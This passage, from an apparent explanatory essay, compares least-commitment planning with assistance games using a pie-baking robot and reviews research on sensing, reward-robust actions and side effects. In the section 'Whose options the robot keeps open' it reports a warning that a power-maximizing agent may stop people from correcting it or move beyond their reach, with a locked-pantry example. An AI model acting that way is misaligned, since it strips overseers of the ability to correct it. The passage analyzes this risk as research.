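where *s* is the reliability of the sensor, *C*(*D*) is the cost when the default is right, *C*(*DS*) the cost when it is wrong and the sensor is right, and *C*(*DSI*) the cost when both are wrong and a person has to intervene. With one unknown there are five such strategies to compare. The number of costs to measure grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so Krebsbach and colleagues concluded that a planner would need rules of thumb.

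Some planners still guess and then check. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026), a robot in a scavenger hunt has to find a hint without knowing where it is. The planner assumes the hint is in the most likely place and includes an explicit step in the plan to check this by observation. If the hint isn't there, the planner replans from the robot's current position. This works well when the only consequence of a wrong guess is a walk to the wrong room.

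Some mistakes can't be undone. In a simulated rescue in *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration* (2026), a robot that can see only three squares ahead must find a person and carry them to a safe exit. Some squares are slippery slopes to a lower level, which the robot may be unable to climb back up. The planner marks these squares as points of commitment and keeps the robot off them unless it can already identify a route from there that completes the mission.

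### Committing while the planner is still searching

A robot may have to act before it finishes planning. In *When to Commit to an Action in Online Planning and Search*, Gu, Ruml and colleagues (2022) study a planner that keeps searching while the robot moves and must always have a next action ready. Older methods use fixed rules for how many actions to commit to. Some commit to one action at a time, which keeps options open but makes each search repeat much of the last one. Others commit to the whole sequence that looks best so far, which gives the planner plenty of time to search beyond it but may lead the robot into a dead end.

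Committing early can be useful because the planner can then stop examining the alternatives and look further ahead. Gu and colleagues propose Flexible Action Commitment Search, which weighs this benefit against the risk of choosing badly. The planner estimates the expected cost of committing now and of waiting, and takes the option with the lower estimate. On a poster about the work, Gu and colleagues describe the idea more strictly, as committing when an action is "certainly the best".

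In their worked example, the planner has two candidates for the next action, A and B. The best continuation found so far costs 3 after A and 4 after B. The robot's current action will end after 5 more search steps, and the next one will last for 10. If the planner commits to A now, it can spend all 15 steps looking beyond A. If it waits, it has to divide the first 5 between A and B. Gu and colleagues put the chance that it would still prefer A after those 5 steps at 0.7. They estimate the cost of committing at 3.2 and the cost of waiting at

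$$0.7 \times 3.1 + 0.3 \times 4.2 = 3.43$$

The planner therefore commits to A, even though there is a 30% chance that a little more search would have changed its preference.

The example's figures can't be exactly right. The expected cost of the better of two continuations is never more than the expected cost of either, so the figure for committing to A should be 3 or less. Recalculating with the paper's formulas gives about 2.9 for committing and 3.3 for waiting, so the decision is the same. The method also seems to undervalue waiting, because the planner would switch to B only if further search made B look better than A, but the formula still uses B's original expected cost.

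Gu and colleagues tested the method on maps of 50 by 200 squares with "tar pits" that take a very long time to leave. On one kind of map, a planner that commits too far ahead is slowed by small pits near the start. On another, an open stretch leads to a large pit, which the planner can avoid only by searching well ahead while it crosses the open stretch. Each fixed rule did badly on at least one of these kinds of map. The flexible method was nearly as fast as an agent that knew the best route from the beginning, including on maps with both hazards. The maps were designed to bring out this difference, and Gu and colleagues call the work preliminary.

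The method doesn't take deadlines into account. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) points out that a cooking robot may have to put water on to boil before it has a final plan for the ingredients, or dinner will be late. Heating the oven early would also save the pie robot time, at much less risk than peeling the apples early. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) defines the general problem of weighing the time saved by acting early against the risk of a wrong, perhaps irreversible, action. It shows that the problem is intractable, though some special cases are easy and simple greedy methods did well on the test problems.

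### Plans with gaps for missing objects

In the pie run, the planner started with the pantry's contents, but a household robot often has to plan without being sure whether there are cherries or where they are. *Least Commitment Planning for the Object Scouting Problem* (Merlin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the partial-order planner to this case as SPOP, the Scouting Partial-Order Planner.

SPOP works backward from the goal and, where possible, meets each condition with objects it knows about. If only an action on an unseen object would meet a condition, SPOP uses a placeholder for that object and adds two kinds of step. A "find" step sends the robot to look for the object, and a "resolve" step marks a gap that the planner will fill later. For the pie, SPOP would plan the crust, the oven and the baking in full, and add "find a fruit" followed by "resolve: filling ready".

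When the robot reaches the resolve step, it has seen the fruit, and SPOP makes a small plan for the filling. SPOP can't reorder steps the robot has already carried out, so it can't repair threats in the normal way. Instead, it adds to the small plan's goal every condition that an earlier step supplied and a later step still needs. If the crust is already made, the goal becomes "filling ready, and crust still ready".

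This protects the earlier work only if a suitable small plan exists. Suppose the kitchen has one bowl and no sink, and SPOP has put the resolve step before the crust. The small plan would have to produce a filling and leave the bowl clean, which is impossible. An ordinary partial-order planner would have put the crust first, but SPOP has no basis for doing so because its plan doesn't yet show that filling the gap will dirty the bowl.

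Merlin and colleagues compared SPOP with the simpler planner that Merlin, Parr and colleagues described in *Robot Task Planning Under Local Observability*. The simpler planner picks a missing object at random, searches for it, and replans from scratch when it sees something new. In one test, the robot had to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich in a simulated kitchen, with the ingredients hidden in cupboards. The table gives averages over 100 trials with no irrelevant objects. "Hints" means the robot knows where each object is likely to be.

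| Planner | Actions, 10 cupboards | Actions, 50 cupboards | Planning time in seconds, 50 cupboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where everything is | 17.5 | 18.6 | 0.16 |
| Random choice of object, no hints | 28.1 | 91.4 | 5.74 |
| Random choice of object, hints | 25.0 | 71.0 | 4.55 |
| SPOP, no hints | 30.0 | 93.7 | 3.36 |
| SPOP, hints | 22.3 | 28.0 | 1.46 |

Without hints, SPOP planned faster than the random method, but the robot did slightly more work. Knowing that the sandwich needs jelly doesn't help much if the jelly could be in any of 50 cupboards, and a robot that opens cupboards at random looking for the wrong object also finds the right ones. With hints, SPOP needed fewer than half as many actions as the competing method in the large kitchen, because the gaps in its plan identified the object the robot needed and the hints indicated where to look for it.

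SPOP planned more slowly than the baseline when 100 irrelevant objects were packed into 10 cupboards, taking 5.7 seconds with hints against 4.4. In a crowded cupboard, a search for an irrelevant object often finds the needed one. SPOP's plans were still shorter. In a more realistic simulated home, SPOP made coffee in 41 seconds on average, against 67 for the baseline. Both took about the same time to make a whole breakfast of toast, omelet and coffee, because the robot had to search nearly everywhere anyway.

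SPOP is better at identifying what to look for than at scheduling the search. It requires a find step to come before the resolve step that depends on it, but it does not require the search to come before unrelated work. A robot could mix and roll a crust before discovering that there is no fruit in the house. In *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search*, Arnob, Merlin and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of the search as part of the planning problem, along with the question of which objects the task needs.

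## Postponing choices that depend on an unknown reward

A robot making a pie can open the cupboards to find out where the cherries are, but to find out whether the person wants cherries, it has to ask her, watch what she does, or wait until she mentions it. An assistance game treats her wish as another hidden part of the world, so a single plan can include both work and questions. The robot might make the crust, ask about the filling when she gets home, and then prepare the fruit she names.

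### Asking as one action among others

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' POMDP, the robot acts on the state of the kitchen, *s*, and its belief about θ, *b*. If we hold the person's way of behaving fixed, the value of the robot's best policy satisfies

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \left[ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid s,b,a)\, V(s_o,b_o) \right]$$

The variable *o* ranges over everything the robot might observe after the action, including what the person does or says. The next state is *s_o*, and the updated belief is *b_o*. The first sum is the average immediate reward. The second is the average of what the robot can achieve from the next state with its new belief. A question adds nothing to the first sum, but it can raise the second considerably.

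Suppose the crust is ready, the right pie is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and the probability that apple is right is 0.6. Each step subtracts 1 from the total, with no discounting. If the robot fills the crust with apples now, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. If the robot first asks the person, who is in the room and can answer at once, it will use the right fruit, and the result is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Asking is therefore worth 4, all of it from making the right pie more often.

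By the same reasoning, the robot can work out which questions can wait. Its steps until the crust is done are the same whether she says apple or cherry, so an early answer is no more useful than one that arrives when the crust is done. If she is out, asking is pointless, because the robot would hear nothing whichever pie she wanted and so would learn nothing about her preference.

### Learning the reward first or along the way

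Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for this way of working in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah explained it on the podcast TalkRL, where he said that the model was older than the paper and that the paper gave his reasons for preferring that model to the alternative, which he calls reward learning.

A reward-learning system has two modules. The first interacts with a person and produces a guess about her reward function, perhaps as a probability for each candidate. The second uses that guess, without asking any more questions, to act so as to get as much reward as possible on average. An assistance system does both jobs in one module, so its plans can depend on things it expects to learn later.

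In the paper's example, a robot is making a pie for Alice, who is at the office where it can't reach her. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three have the same crust. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust, ask Alice which filling she wants when she returns, and then add it. A reward-learning robot can't make that plan because its cooking module can't ask questions. It has to wait for Alice before it starts cooking, or guess and probably get the filling wrong.

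Shah and colleagues also showed that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game in which all communication happens before any acting. The restriction only removes options, so the best reward-learning policy can't do better than the best assistance policy for the same problem. In the pie case, an engineer could get around the restriction by writing a rule to make the crust first. But someone would then have to work out in advance which parts of every task don't depend on the unknown reward, whereas the assistance model does this as part of planning.

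Combining the two modules also affects which questions the robot asks. Shah imagined a new household robot that asks when its owner likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable, and then what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if Martians landed. All three questions are about her reward function, so a module that only tries to learn the reward, without considering which situations the robot is likely to face, has no basis for skipping the last two. If there is one chance in a thousand that the robot will ever paint the house, and the right colour is worth 10 more than the wrong one, the answer is worth at most 0.01 today. An assistive robot would wait to ask until painting became likely.

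A robot can also learn without asking. In another of Shah's examples, the robot starts with an obviously useful job, putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. While doing this, it notices the person collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward-learning robot could watch her bake one day and help the next time, but it couldn't learn and help while she was making the same pie.

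These arguments are about ideal agents. Shah said that the paper defines a mathematical problem and analyzes how an optimal agent would behave, without considering how to build one. He also distinguished what a system does from how people train it. Designers could use human feedback to train a system that asks questions as it acts, or one that settles the reward first. The example of the pie for Alice is therefore good evidence of what a correct solution looks like, but it doesn't show that any particular trained system has learned that solution.

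### The most that any policy can achieve

We can say exactly when doing the settled work first loses nothing. Let *V*\*_θ be the value the robot could achieve from the start if someone told it that the true reward was θ. A robot that knows θ can always copy the actions of one that doesn't. So whatever policy π the ignorant robot follows, it gets at most *V*\*_θ when θ is the true reward. Averaging over its belief gives

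$$V^\pi \le \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, V^*_\theta$$

In the first pie kitchen, the right pie is worth 6.56 at the start with a discount factor of 0.9, so no policy can be worth more than 6.56 on average, whatever the robot asks or guesses.

A policy reaches this bound if it meets three conditions:

- Until it learns the reward, it takes only reward-robust actions.
- It learns the reward at no cost, meaning without spending a step or giving up anything of value, before its first reward-dependent choice.
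- After that, it acts optimally for the reward it has learned.

To see why, let θ be any candidate reward. A reward-robust action has the highest *Q*_θ, so its immediate reward plus the best return still available afterwards equals, on average, the best return available before it. The same holds for each further reward-robust action. When the robot learns that θ is the true reward, it follows the optimal policy for θ, so its expected total is *V*\*_θ. This is true for every θ, and averaging over θ gives the bound.

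In the kitchen, the robot mixes the dough, heats the oven and rolls out the crust. If it learns the filling then, the right pie is two steps away and is worth 9.0, or 9.0 × 0.9³ = 6.56 discounted to the start. If learning the filling takes a step, the pie comes one step later and the value falls to 5.90. That is below the bound but well above 3.28, the value of guessing when the two fillings are equally likely. A policy can therefore be the best available without reaching the bound.

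The robot also doesn't need to learn the whole reward function at once. To choose between apples and cherries, it only needs to know which filling she wants, and it can wait until the pie is in the oven to find out whether she wants cream. The same argument applies to each later choice, as long as the robot gets the relevant answer in time.

### An action that is best under every reward and still wrong

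Reward-robust actions can be a mistake if the robot learns the reward too late. Suppose a frozen crust will spoil unless the robot fills it as soon as it thaws. The robot can thaw the crust and fill it immediately, making a pie worth 10 if the filling is right and 0 if it is wrong. Or it can phone the person first and be certain to use the right filling, but the pie will be late and worth only 9.

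| Action | Value if the robot knows she wants apple | Value if the robot knows she wants cherry | Value if it knows only that they are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: thaw the crust and fill it now | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B: phone, then fill it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A is the best action under each candidate reward, so it is reward-robust by definition. But for a robot that doesn't know the reward, A is worth 5, compared with 9 for the alternative. The values in the middle columns assume that the robot already knows which fruit to use, whereas A makes it choose a fruit before it can find out. A is the better choice only if the robot is more than 90% sure of the filling.

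Some practical methods make this error. QMDP, a common shortcut for solving POMDPs, averages the *Q*_θ values over the robot's belief and picks the action with the highest average. This in effect assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. QMDP would score A at 10 and B at 9, so the robot would thaw the crust. A robot allowed to take any action that suits every candidate reward would do the same. It also needs to check that the action won't force a reward-dependent choice before the answer can arrive.

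### What waiting costs the pie robot

Now suppose the person is out and will be back after two steps. The crust takes two steps and the filling takes one. As before, each step costs 1, the right filling is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and apple has probability 0.6. Asking takes no time once she is home. The robot has three sensible policies:

| Policy | Steps | Chance of the right filling | Average value |
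|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for her, ask, then make everything | 5 | 100% | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill it | 3 | 100% | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Make an apple pie without asking | 3 | 60% | 6 − 3 = 3 |

Even a robot that knew the filling from the start would need three steps, so the bound is 7. Making the crust first reaches that bound. Guessing the filling saves no time here because the robot would be busy with the crust until she returned anyway.

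The return time makes a large difference. The next table shows the same three policies for other return times. If the crust is ready before she is back, the robot in the middle column waits for her.

| She returns after | Wait, then make everything | Crust first, then ask | Guess apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 steps | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 steps | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |
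| 8 steps | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Starting the crust early saves one step for each step of useful work the robot can do while she is away, up to two. If she is there from the start, it saves nothing, so postponing the question has no advantage and can even do harm. If there is a 10% chance that she will go out for the day while the robot is rolling the crust, a robot that postpones its question gets an average of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6 instead of 7. Krebsbach and colleagues similarly found in their tool-box tests that sensing early was often better.

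If she is away for more than six steps, the robot should guess. Once the crust is ready, her answer raises the chance of the right filling from 60% to 100%, which is worth 4, so the robot should wait at most four more steps for it. If the likelier filling has probability *p*, the longest worthwhile wait is 10 × (1 − *p*) steps. If the person took a peeler from the drawer before she went out, the likelihoods from the earlier peeler example raise the probability of apple from 0.6 to 0.82, and the longest worthwhile wait falls to 1.8 steps. With the peeler taken and her return due after four steps, the robot should make an apple pie as soon as the crust is ready.

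So far the crust has been the same for every pie. Suppose instead that she might want a gluten-free crust, with probability *q*, and that the robot can learn this only when she gets back. An ordinary crust is then no longer reward-robust. If it is wrong, the robot has to spend two more steps and 3 on new ingredients, a loss of 5 in all. Making the crust first is worth 7 − 5*q*, while waiting is still worth 5. Starting early is therefore better as long as

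$$7 - 5q > 5, \quad \text{that is, when } q < 0.4$$

The threshold is the two steps saved divided by the cost of 5 for redoing the work. If the ingredients were free, a wrong crust would cost only the two steps the robot would otherwise have spent waiting, and starting early would be better for any *q* below 1. If they cost 8, the robot should start only when *q* is below 0.2. If she is at home, the robot should ask her before mixing anything, however small *q* is, because asking costs nothing and could prevent a wrong crust.

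An action can therefore be worth taking early even if it doesn't suit every candidate reward. The robot has to weigh the time the action saves against how likely it is to be wrong and how hard it would be to undo.

### Working out such a policy in larger problems

In the pie problem we could list every sensible policy, but in larger problems the number of possible beliefs and plans grows too quickly to list them all. The method in De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* searches only some of them. Its assistant gives advice of the form "have you considered doing this?", and the person decides whether to follow it. The assistant does not know her reward function or the biases that might lead her to reject good advice.

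In each round of planning, the program draws one reward function and one set of biases from its current belief. It then simulates a series of suggestions and that person's reactions, and uses the resulting reward to update its estimate of each suggestion. After many rounds, the estimates reflect both what the assistant would learn and what the person would gain. Suggesting apples helps the assistant learn which filling the person wants, because someone who wants apple would probably agree and someone who wants cherry would probably refuse. The assistant learns nothing about the filling by suggesting that the person heat the oven, since both would agree.

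De Peuter and Kaski compared this approach with assistants that first learn the reward function and then make all the decisions themselves. In two simulated problems, planning a day trip and managing stock when demand is uncertain, their assistant earned significantly more reward for the person. The people were also simulated, and the assistant predicted their behaviour using the same kind of model that the paper proposes for people in general, so real users may be harder to predict. De Peuter and Kaski also cite earlier work showing that it isn't always possible to work out a person's biases and reward function from behaviour alone. Someone who turns down an apple pie may dislike apples or may just be in the habit of refusing suggestions.

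They point out that an assistant acting on its own has to be more cautious than one that only gives advice, because it can't rely on the person to reject a bad decision. A robot that asks "Shall I peel the apples?" can safely be wrong more often than one that peels them without asking.

Other researchers have approached the computing problem differently. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant on a much larger problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. They measure an algorithm by its "assistance regret", which is how much less reward the person and assistant collect together than the best pair of policies in hindsight would have collected.

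### When the answer comes at an unknown time

In all these examples the robot can do something to learn what the person wants. It can't in what Turner and colleagues call a delayed specification game, because the person reveals her reward function at a random time that the robot can't influence. One of their examples is an Uber driver who has no passenger yet. The driver can't find out where the next passenger will want to go, but can move to a spot within quick reach of many of the likely passengers.

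Once the robot knows the reward, it should simply follow the best policy for it. The harder question is what to do before then. Turner and colleagues proved that the value of any such policy is the sum of two parts:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}(s_t)\right]$$

Here *t* is the time when the answer arrives, *s_i* is the state at step *i*, and *R̄* is the average of the candidate reward functions. The factor 1 − γ rescales the total so that a reward of 1 at every step counts as 1. The first part is the average reward that the robot collects while it waits. The second depends on how well the state it has reached at time *t* would let it pursue whichever reward turns out to be true. They measure this ability with

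$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

which is the average, over the candidate rewards, of the best the robot could do from state *s* onward. It leaves out the reward for *s* itself because the robot can no longer influence that.

Suppose the robot has a finished crust, and each of the two fillings is equally likely to be the right one. The right pie gives a reward of 1 at every step from the time it is ready, the wrong one gives nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. Filling the crust takes one step and can't be undone. If the robot keeps the crust empty until it learns which filling is right, it can have the right pie one step later, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If it has already filled the crust, the pie is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, for an average of 5. The empty crust has an average reward of 0 and a POWER of 1, while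 a filled one has an average reward of 0.5 and a POWER of 0.5.

Which is better depends on how soon the answer is likely to come. Turner and colleagues showed that if there is a fixed chance *p* of an answer at each step, the robot can treat the problem as an ordinary one with nothing hidden. It uses a discount factor of (1 − *p*)γ and gives each state the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s)\right]$$

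This makes the problem far easier to solve. It also means that the best policy depends only on the current state, not on how long the robot has already waited.

For the empty crust, *R*′ is 9*p*. For the filled one it is 0.5(1 − *p*) + 5*p*. The robot can stay in either state until the answer comes, so it should keep the crust empty when

$$9p > 0.5(1-p) + 5p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

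Filling the crust earns an average of 0.5 per step while the robot waits, but it lowers the value of the eventual answer from 9 to 5. At *p* = 1/9, the average wait is nine steps and the two effects cancel. The next table gives the total discounted reward from the moment the crust is ready, before the robot has heard from her.

| Chance of an answer per step | Average wait | Keep the crust empty | Fill it now |
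|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 1/9 | 9 steps | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 7.4 | 4.5 |

With *p* = 0.2, we can check these figures against the two-part formula, which rescales them by 0.1. Filling the crust now gives 0.16 from reward collected while waiting and 0.29 from POWER, or 0.45 in total. Keeping it empty gives nothing while waiting and 0.58 from POWER.

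The more confident the robot is about the filling, the less reason it has to wait. When apple has probability 0.6, keeping the crust empty is better only if *p* is above 1/6. When apple has probability 0.9, waiting can at best equal the value of making an apple pie immediately, even if the robot is certain to hear from her at the next step, so it should fill the crust now.

A fixed chance per step is a natural assumption if all the robot knows is the average wait. If the person has said when she will be back, the robot should use that time instead. In the example with equally likely fillings, it should keep the crust empty if she is due within six steps and fill it if she is due later. An uncertain return with an average wait of nine steps is as good as a certain return between six and seven steps away, because she might return early, when a correct pie is worth most.

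If the person will never say what she wants, the formula reduces to maximizing the average reward, so the robot should fill the crust at once. If every state has the same average reward, only POWER matters, and the robot should keep as much of its ability to serve the candidate rewards as it can.

### Testing the idea in small worlds

Turner and colleagues intended the game as a precise account of side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing a goal that leaves something out. A robot rewarded only for the pie may break a bowl to save a step. If it expects to learn the full reward later, breaking the bowl may lower the value it can achieve then. An earlier method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), reduces side effects by penalizing actions according to how much they change the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Preserving that ability is consistent with the formula,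 though Turner and colleagues did not derive AUP from it.

One experiment compared AUP with an ordinary agent in two small grid worlds. In Options, the shortest way to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. In Damage, the agent can bump into a pacing person. Neither agent knew the true reward, and each followed its own policy for ten steps. Each agent's score was the reward it had earned by then under the true reward function, plus the most it could still earn.

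With 1,000 random reward functions, AUP scored higher than the ordinary agent in 78% of cases in Options and 49% in Damage, where the median difference was close to zero. Turner and colleagues did not know why the results differed between the two worlds. When the true reward included a penalty for the side effect, AUP's advantage was large, 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage, but it was designed to do well in exactly these cases. A more informative test used the exact opposite reward, so that reaching the goal was bad and the side effect was good. AUP lost only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage, because it had kept the ability to pursue either reward.

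This supports the claim that the score measures what people mean by avoiding side effects, at least in worlds small enough for a program to compute the best policy for every reward. It doesn't help a designer choose which candidate rewards to include. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is hard to specify, and suggest that existing methods work partly because they aren't very sensitive to it.

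### Whose options the robot keeps open

Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that maximizes its own POWER may be undesirable if people share its environment. It might stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective, or go so far away that they can no longer easily reach it to correct it.

Neither can happen in their game, because the robot's actions don't affect when the answer arrives and the person's actions don't change the state of the world. Either could happen in a real kitchen. Suppose the robot keeps both pies possible by locking up the apples and cherries so that nobody eats them before it gets an answer. Its POWER stays high, but the person can't have an apple with her lunch, and the robot's calculation ignores this if its candidate rewards include only pies. The calculation also doesn't penalize staying out of earshot, since the model assumes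 that the answer will reach the robot wherever it is.

The grid-world tests don't show how serious this is. Turner and colleagues also tried a version of AUP that penalizes an agent for gaining ability and rewards it for losing ability. It followed the same policy as ordinary AUP before the correction, so in those worlds the difference between keeping options open and gaining power had no effect on behaviour. To make the robot postpone choices for the person's sake, a designer would need a model that includes the person's actions and lets the robot affect whether she gets to answer.

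## Where the two principles agree and where they differ

In the lecture slides *Plan-Space Planning*, Nau (2004) advises planners not to commit to orderings or objects "until necessary", and the robot that leaves the fruit alone follows the same advice. The two principles differ over what makes a decision necessary. A planner must make a choice when its plan contains a flaw, while the robot must make one when the loss from waiting longer would exceed the value of the answer.

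The table compares the two principles point by point. Its middle column covers schedulers and robots that postpone decisions while they act, because these share something with both principles.

| | Partial-order planner | Scheduler or robot waiting for a fact | Assistant unsure of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it leaves open | the order of steps and the choice of objects | start times, and steps that depend on an observation | choices whose best option differs between candidate rewards |
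| What forces a decision | a flaw that it must repair | a deadline | a deadline, or the rising cost of waiting |
| Where the information comes from | its own work on the rest of the plan | clocks and sensors | what the person says and does |
| What a wrong decision costs | computing time | time and materials, sometimes the whole task | the same, and perhaps a result nobody wanted |
| Why it waits | to search fewer plans | to fit the choice to what happens | to fit the choice to what she wants |

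### The open filling and the unknown wish

In the pie run, the planner added PrepareFilling(*f*) to the plan before choosing a fruit. Similarly, an assistant that hasn't heard from the person doesn't know the reward parameter θ. Both *f* and θ can stand for apple or cherry, and in both cases work on the crust can go ahead before the value is settled.

Chapman's necessary truth, which requires a condition to hold in every completion, also has a counterpart in reward-robustness, which requires an action to be optimal under every candidate reward. For the pie, the two tests select the same steps. With *f* open and both fruits in the pantry, every completion includes making a crust and heating the oven, and both steps are optimal under either reward. Only some completions include peeling apples, which is optimal under only one reward.

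The two principles differ in who settles the open question. The planner chooses which completions to keep, so if a condition holds in only some of them, it can add a constraint that discards the others, as it did when it put the filling after the crust. The robot can't rule out cherry this way, because the person already has her preference. A planner therefore needs only one completion that works, while an assistant has to do well under whichever reward is true.

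An unknown fact about the initial state, such as whether the bowl is clean, is therefore a better model of an unknown wish than an unbound variable is, because a conformant planner can't choose which state the world is in. The comparison is still inexact, because a conformant plan only has to work, whereas a reward-robust action has to be at least as good as every alternative. For example, washing the bowl without looking works whether or not the bowl is clean, but it wastes a step if the bowl is clean.

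### What each is short of

*An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) distinguishes refinement, which adds steps and constraints to a plan, from retraction, which removes ones added earlier. A planner can do both, but a robot that has half-made a pie can only add to the steps it has taken.

With unlimited computing power, a planner wouldn't need least commitment as a search method. In the first pie kitchen, it could list all 120 orders of the five steps and keep the four that work. But an assistant with the same computing power still wouldn't know which pie the person wants. If instead the robot could turn an apple pie into a cherry pie instantly and without waste, it would have no reason to wait for an answer, but its planner would have just as many orders to search.

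This is also why the two wait for different things. The planner's input included the contents of the pantry from the beginning, but it bound *f* to cherries only in the last round of the pie run because its reasoning hadn't reached that fact until then. The robot has to wait for the person's answer, which isn't in its input and can't be derived from it.

Least commitment also doesn't specify how long to wait. The planner has no probabilities for apple and cherry and no penalty for delay. In the previous section's example, the robot needed both to calculate that it should wait at most four steps for the person once the crust was ready. In the 1990s, researchers built least-commitment planners for actions with uncertain outcomes. These planners look for a plan whose chance of success exceeds a set threshold, but the threshold doesn't measure the value of waiting.

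### Actions that are best under no known reward

Suppose the crust is ready, the person will be home soon, and the robot has two bowls. The right pie is worth 10, and each bowl of prepared fruit costs 1 in ingredients. If the right fruit isn't ready when she gets home and says what she wants, the extra wait lowers the total value by 4. The probability that she wants apple is 0.6.

| What the robot prepares before she is home | Value if she wants apple | Value if she wants cherry | Average value |
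|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Cherries | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Preparing both fillings is the best choice for a robot that doesn't know what she wants, but it is not optimal under either reward. A test that accepted only actions optimal under every candidate reward would reject it, and so would a test that accepted any action optimal under at least one. The same is true of phoning first in the frozen-crust example. Preparing neither fruit keeps the most ingredients and commits the robot least, but it has the lowest average of the four options.

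*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) gives a larger example that uses no probabilities for the rewards. We can picture it as an agent that moves between two rooms, A and B, and has to finish in A. Moving takes one step and gives no reward. Each room has a familiar job, which gives a reward of 2 per step in A and 3 in B, and an unfamiliar one, which gives 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B. The agent learns the reward of an unfamiliar job by doing it once.

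Zhang and colleagues judge a policy by its maximum regret, which is the largest possible gap between its earnings and those of an agent that knew the pay. With 13 steps, their method tries each room's unfamiliar job once, settles on whichever job pays best, and returns to A in time. In the worst case, both unfamiliar jobs pay the minimum and the method earns 28. An agent that knew the pay would have gone straight to the familiar job in B and earned 33, so the regret is 5.

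An agent that knew the pay rates would never have reason to try a job once and then leave. Among the policies that are optimal for some set of pay rates, the smallest maximum regret is 31. The policy that achieves this does the unfamiliar job in A for all 13 steps, so if that job pays 1, the agent earns 13 instead of the 44 it could have earned in B. An agent that considers only what it would do if it knew the pay rates can therefore lose a lot, even when nobody can say how likely each set of rates is.

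Inferring a person's goal is difficult when there are many possible goals or nobody can list them. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues propose an assistant that instead tries to increase her empowerment, a measure of her ability to control what happens around her. This assistant would probably prepare both fruits, since she could then have either pie. But by the calculation above, preparing only apples is better once the chance that she wants apple pie exceeds 0.8, and an objective that ignores her likely goals cannot account for this.

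### The closer ancestor

Of the two older fields, execution-time scheduling and sensing is closer to the assistant's problem than the search for an ordering. The three strengths of controllability carry over almost directly:

- Strong controllability corresponds to a course of action that is optimal under every candidate reward, so the robot never needs an answer.
- Weak controllability corresponds to having an optimal policy for each reward, which is always true in these models.
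- Dynamic controllability corresponds to a policy that does as well as if the robot had known the reward from the start, because each answer arrives before the robot needs it.

The two principles also restrict information in the same way, since neither a dynamic scheduling strategy nor an assistant's policy may depend on anything the robot hasn't yet observed. The twenty-minute custard and the frozen crust both fail because the decision is due before the information arrives. BUMP's choice between sensing a bolt and guessing its size resembles the robot's choice between asking and guessing, and both have a threshold for when a guess is good enough.

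Partial-order search contributed the idea of a plan with marked gaps, which SPOP uses when it plans around missing objects. But SPOP fills those gaps with what the robot sees, so even in SPOP the waiting happens during execution.

People differ from sensors, though, in a way that the scheduling work doesn't cover. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot learns from a person's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Suppose she is equally likely to want an apple pie or a cherry pie, and she has left the counter empty. If she sets out apples nine times in ten when she wants apple, and never otherwise, the empty counter lowers the probability that she wants apple to 9%. If she sets them out only one time in five, it lowers the probability to 44%.

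A person whose reward the robot doesn't know can also change her behaviour to make it more informative. In the paperclip example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes its batch. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples would be worth 1.02, and one of each 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 on the robot's. BUMP didn't have to account for this, because a bolt's size doesn't depend on how the robot will use the reading.

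### Whether one influenced the other

Judging by their citations, papers on assistance games do not appear to draw on least-commitment planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite no work on it. Their reduction to a POMDP builds on a result from decentralized control, in which several controllers each observe only part of the system.

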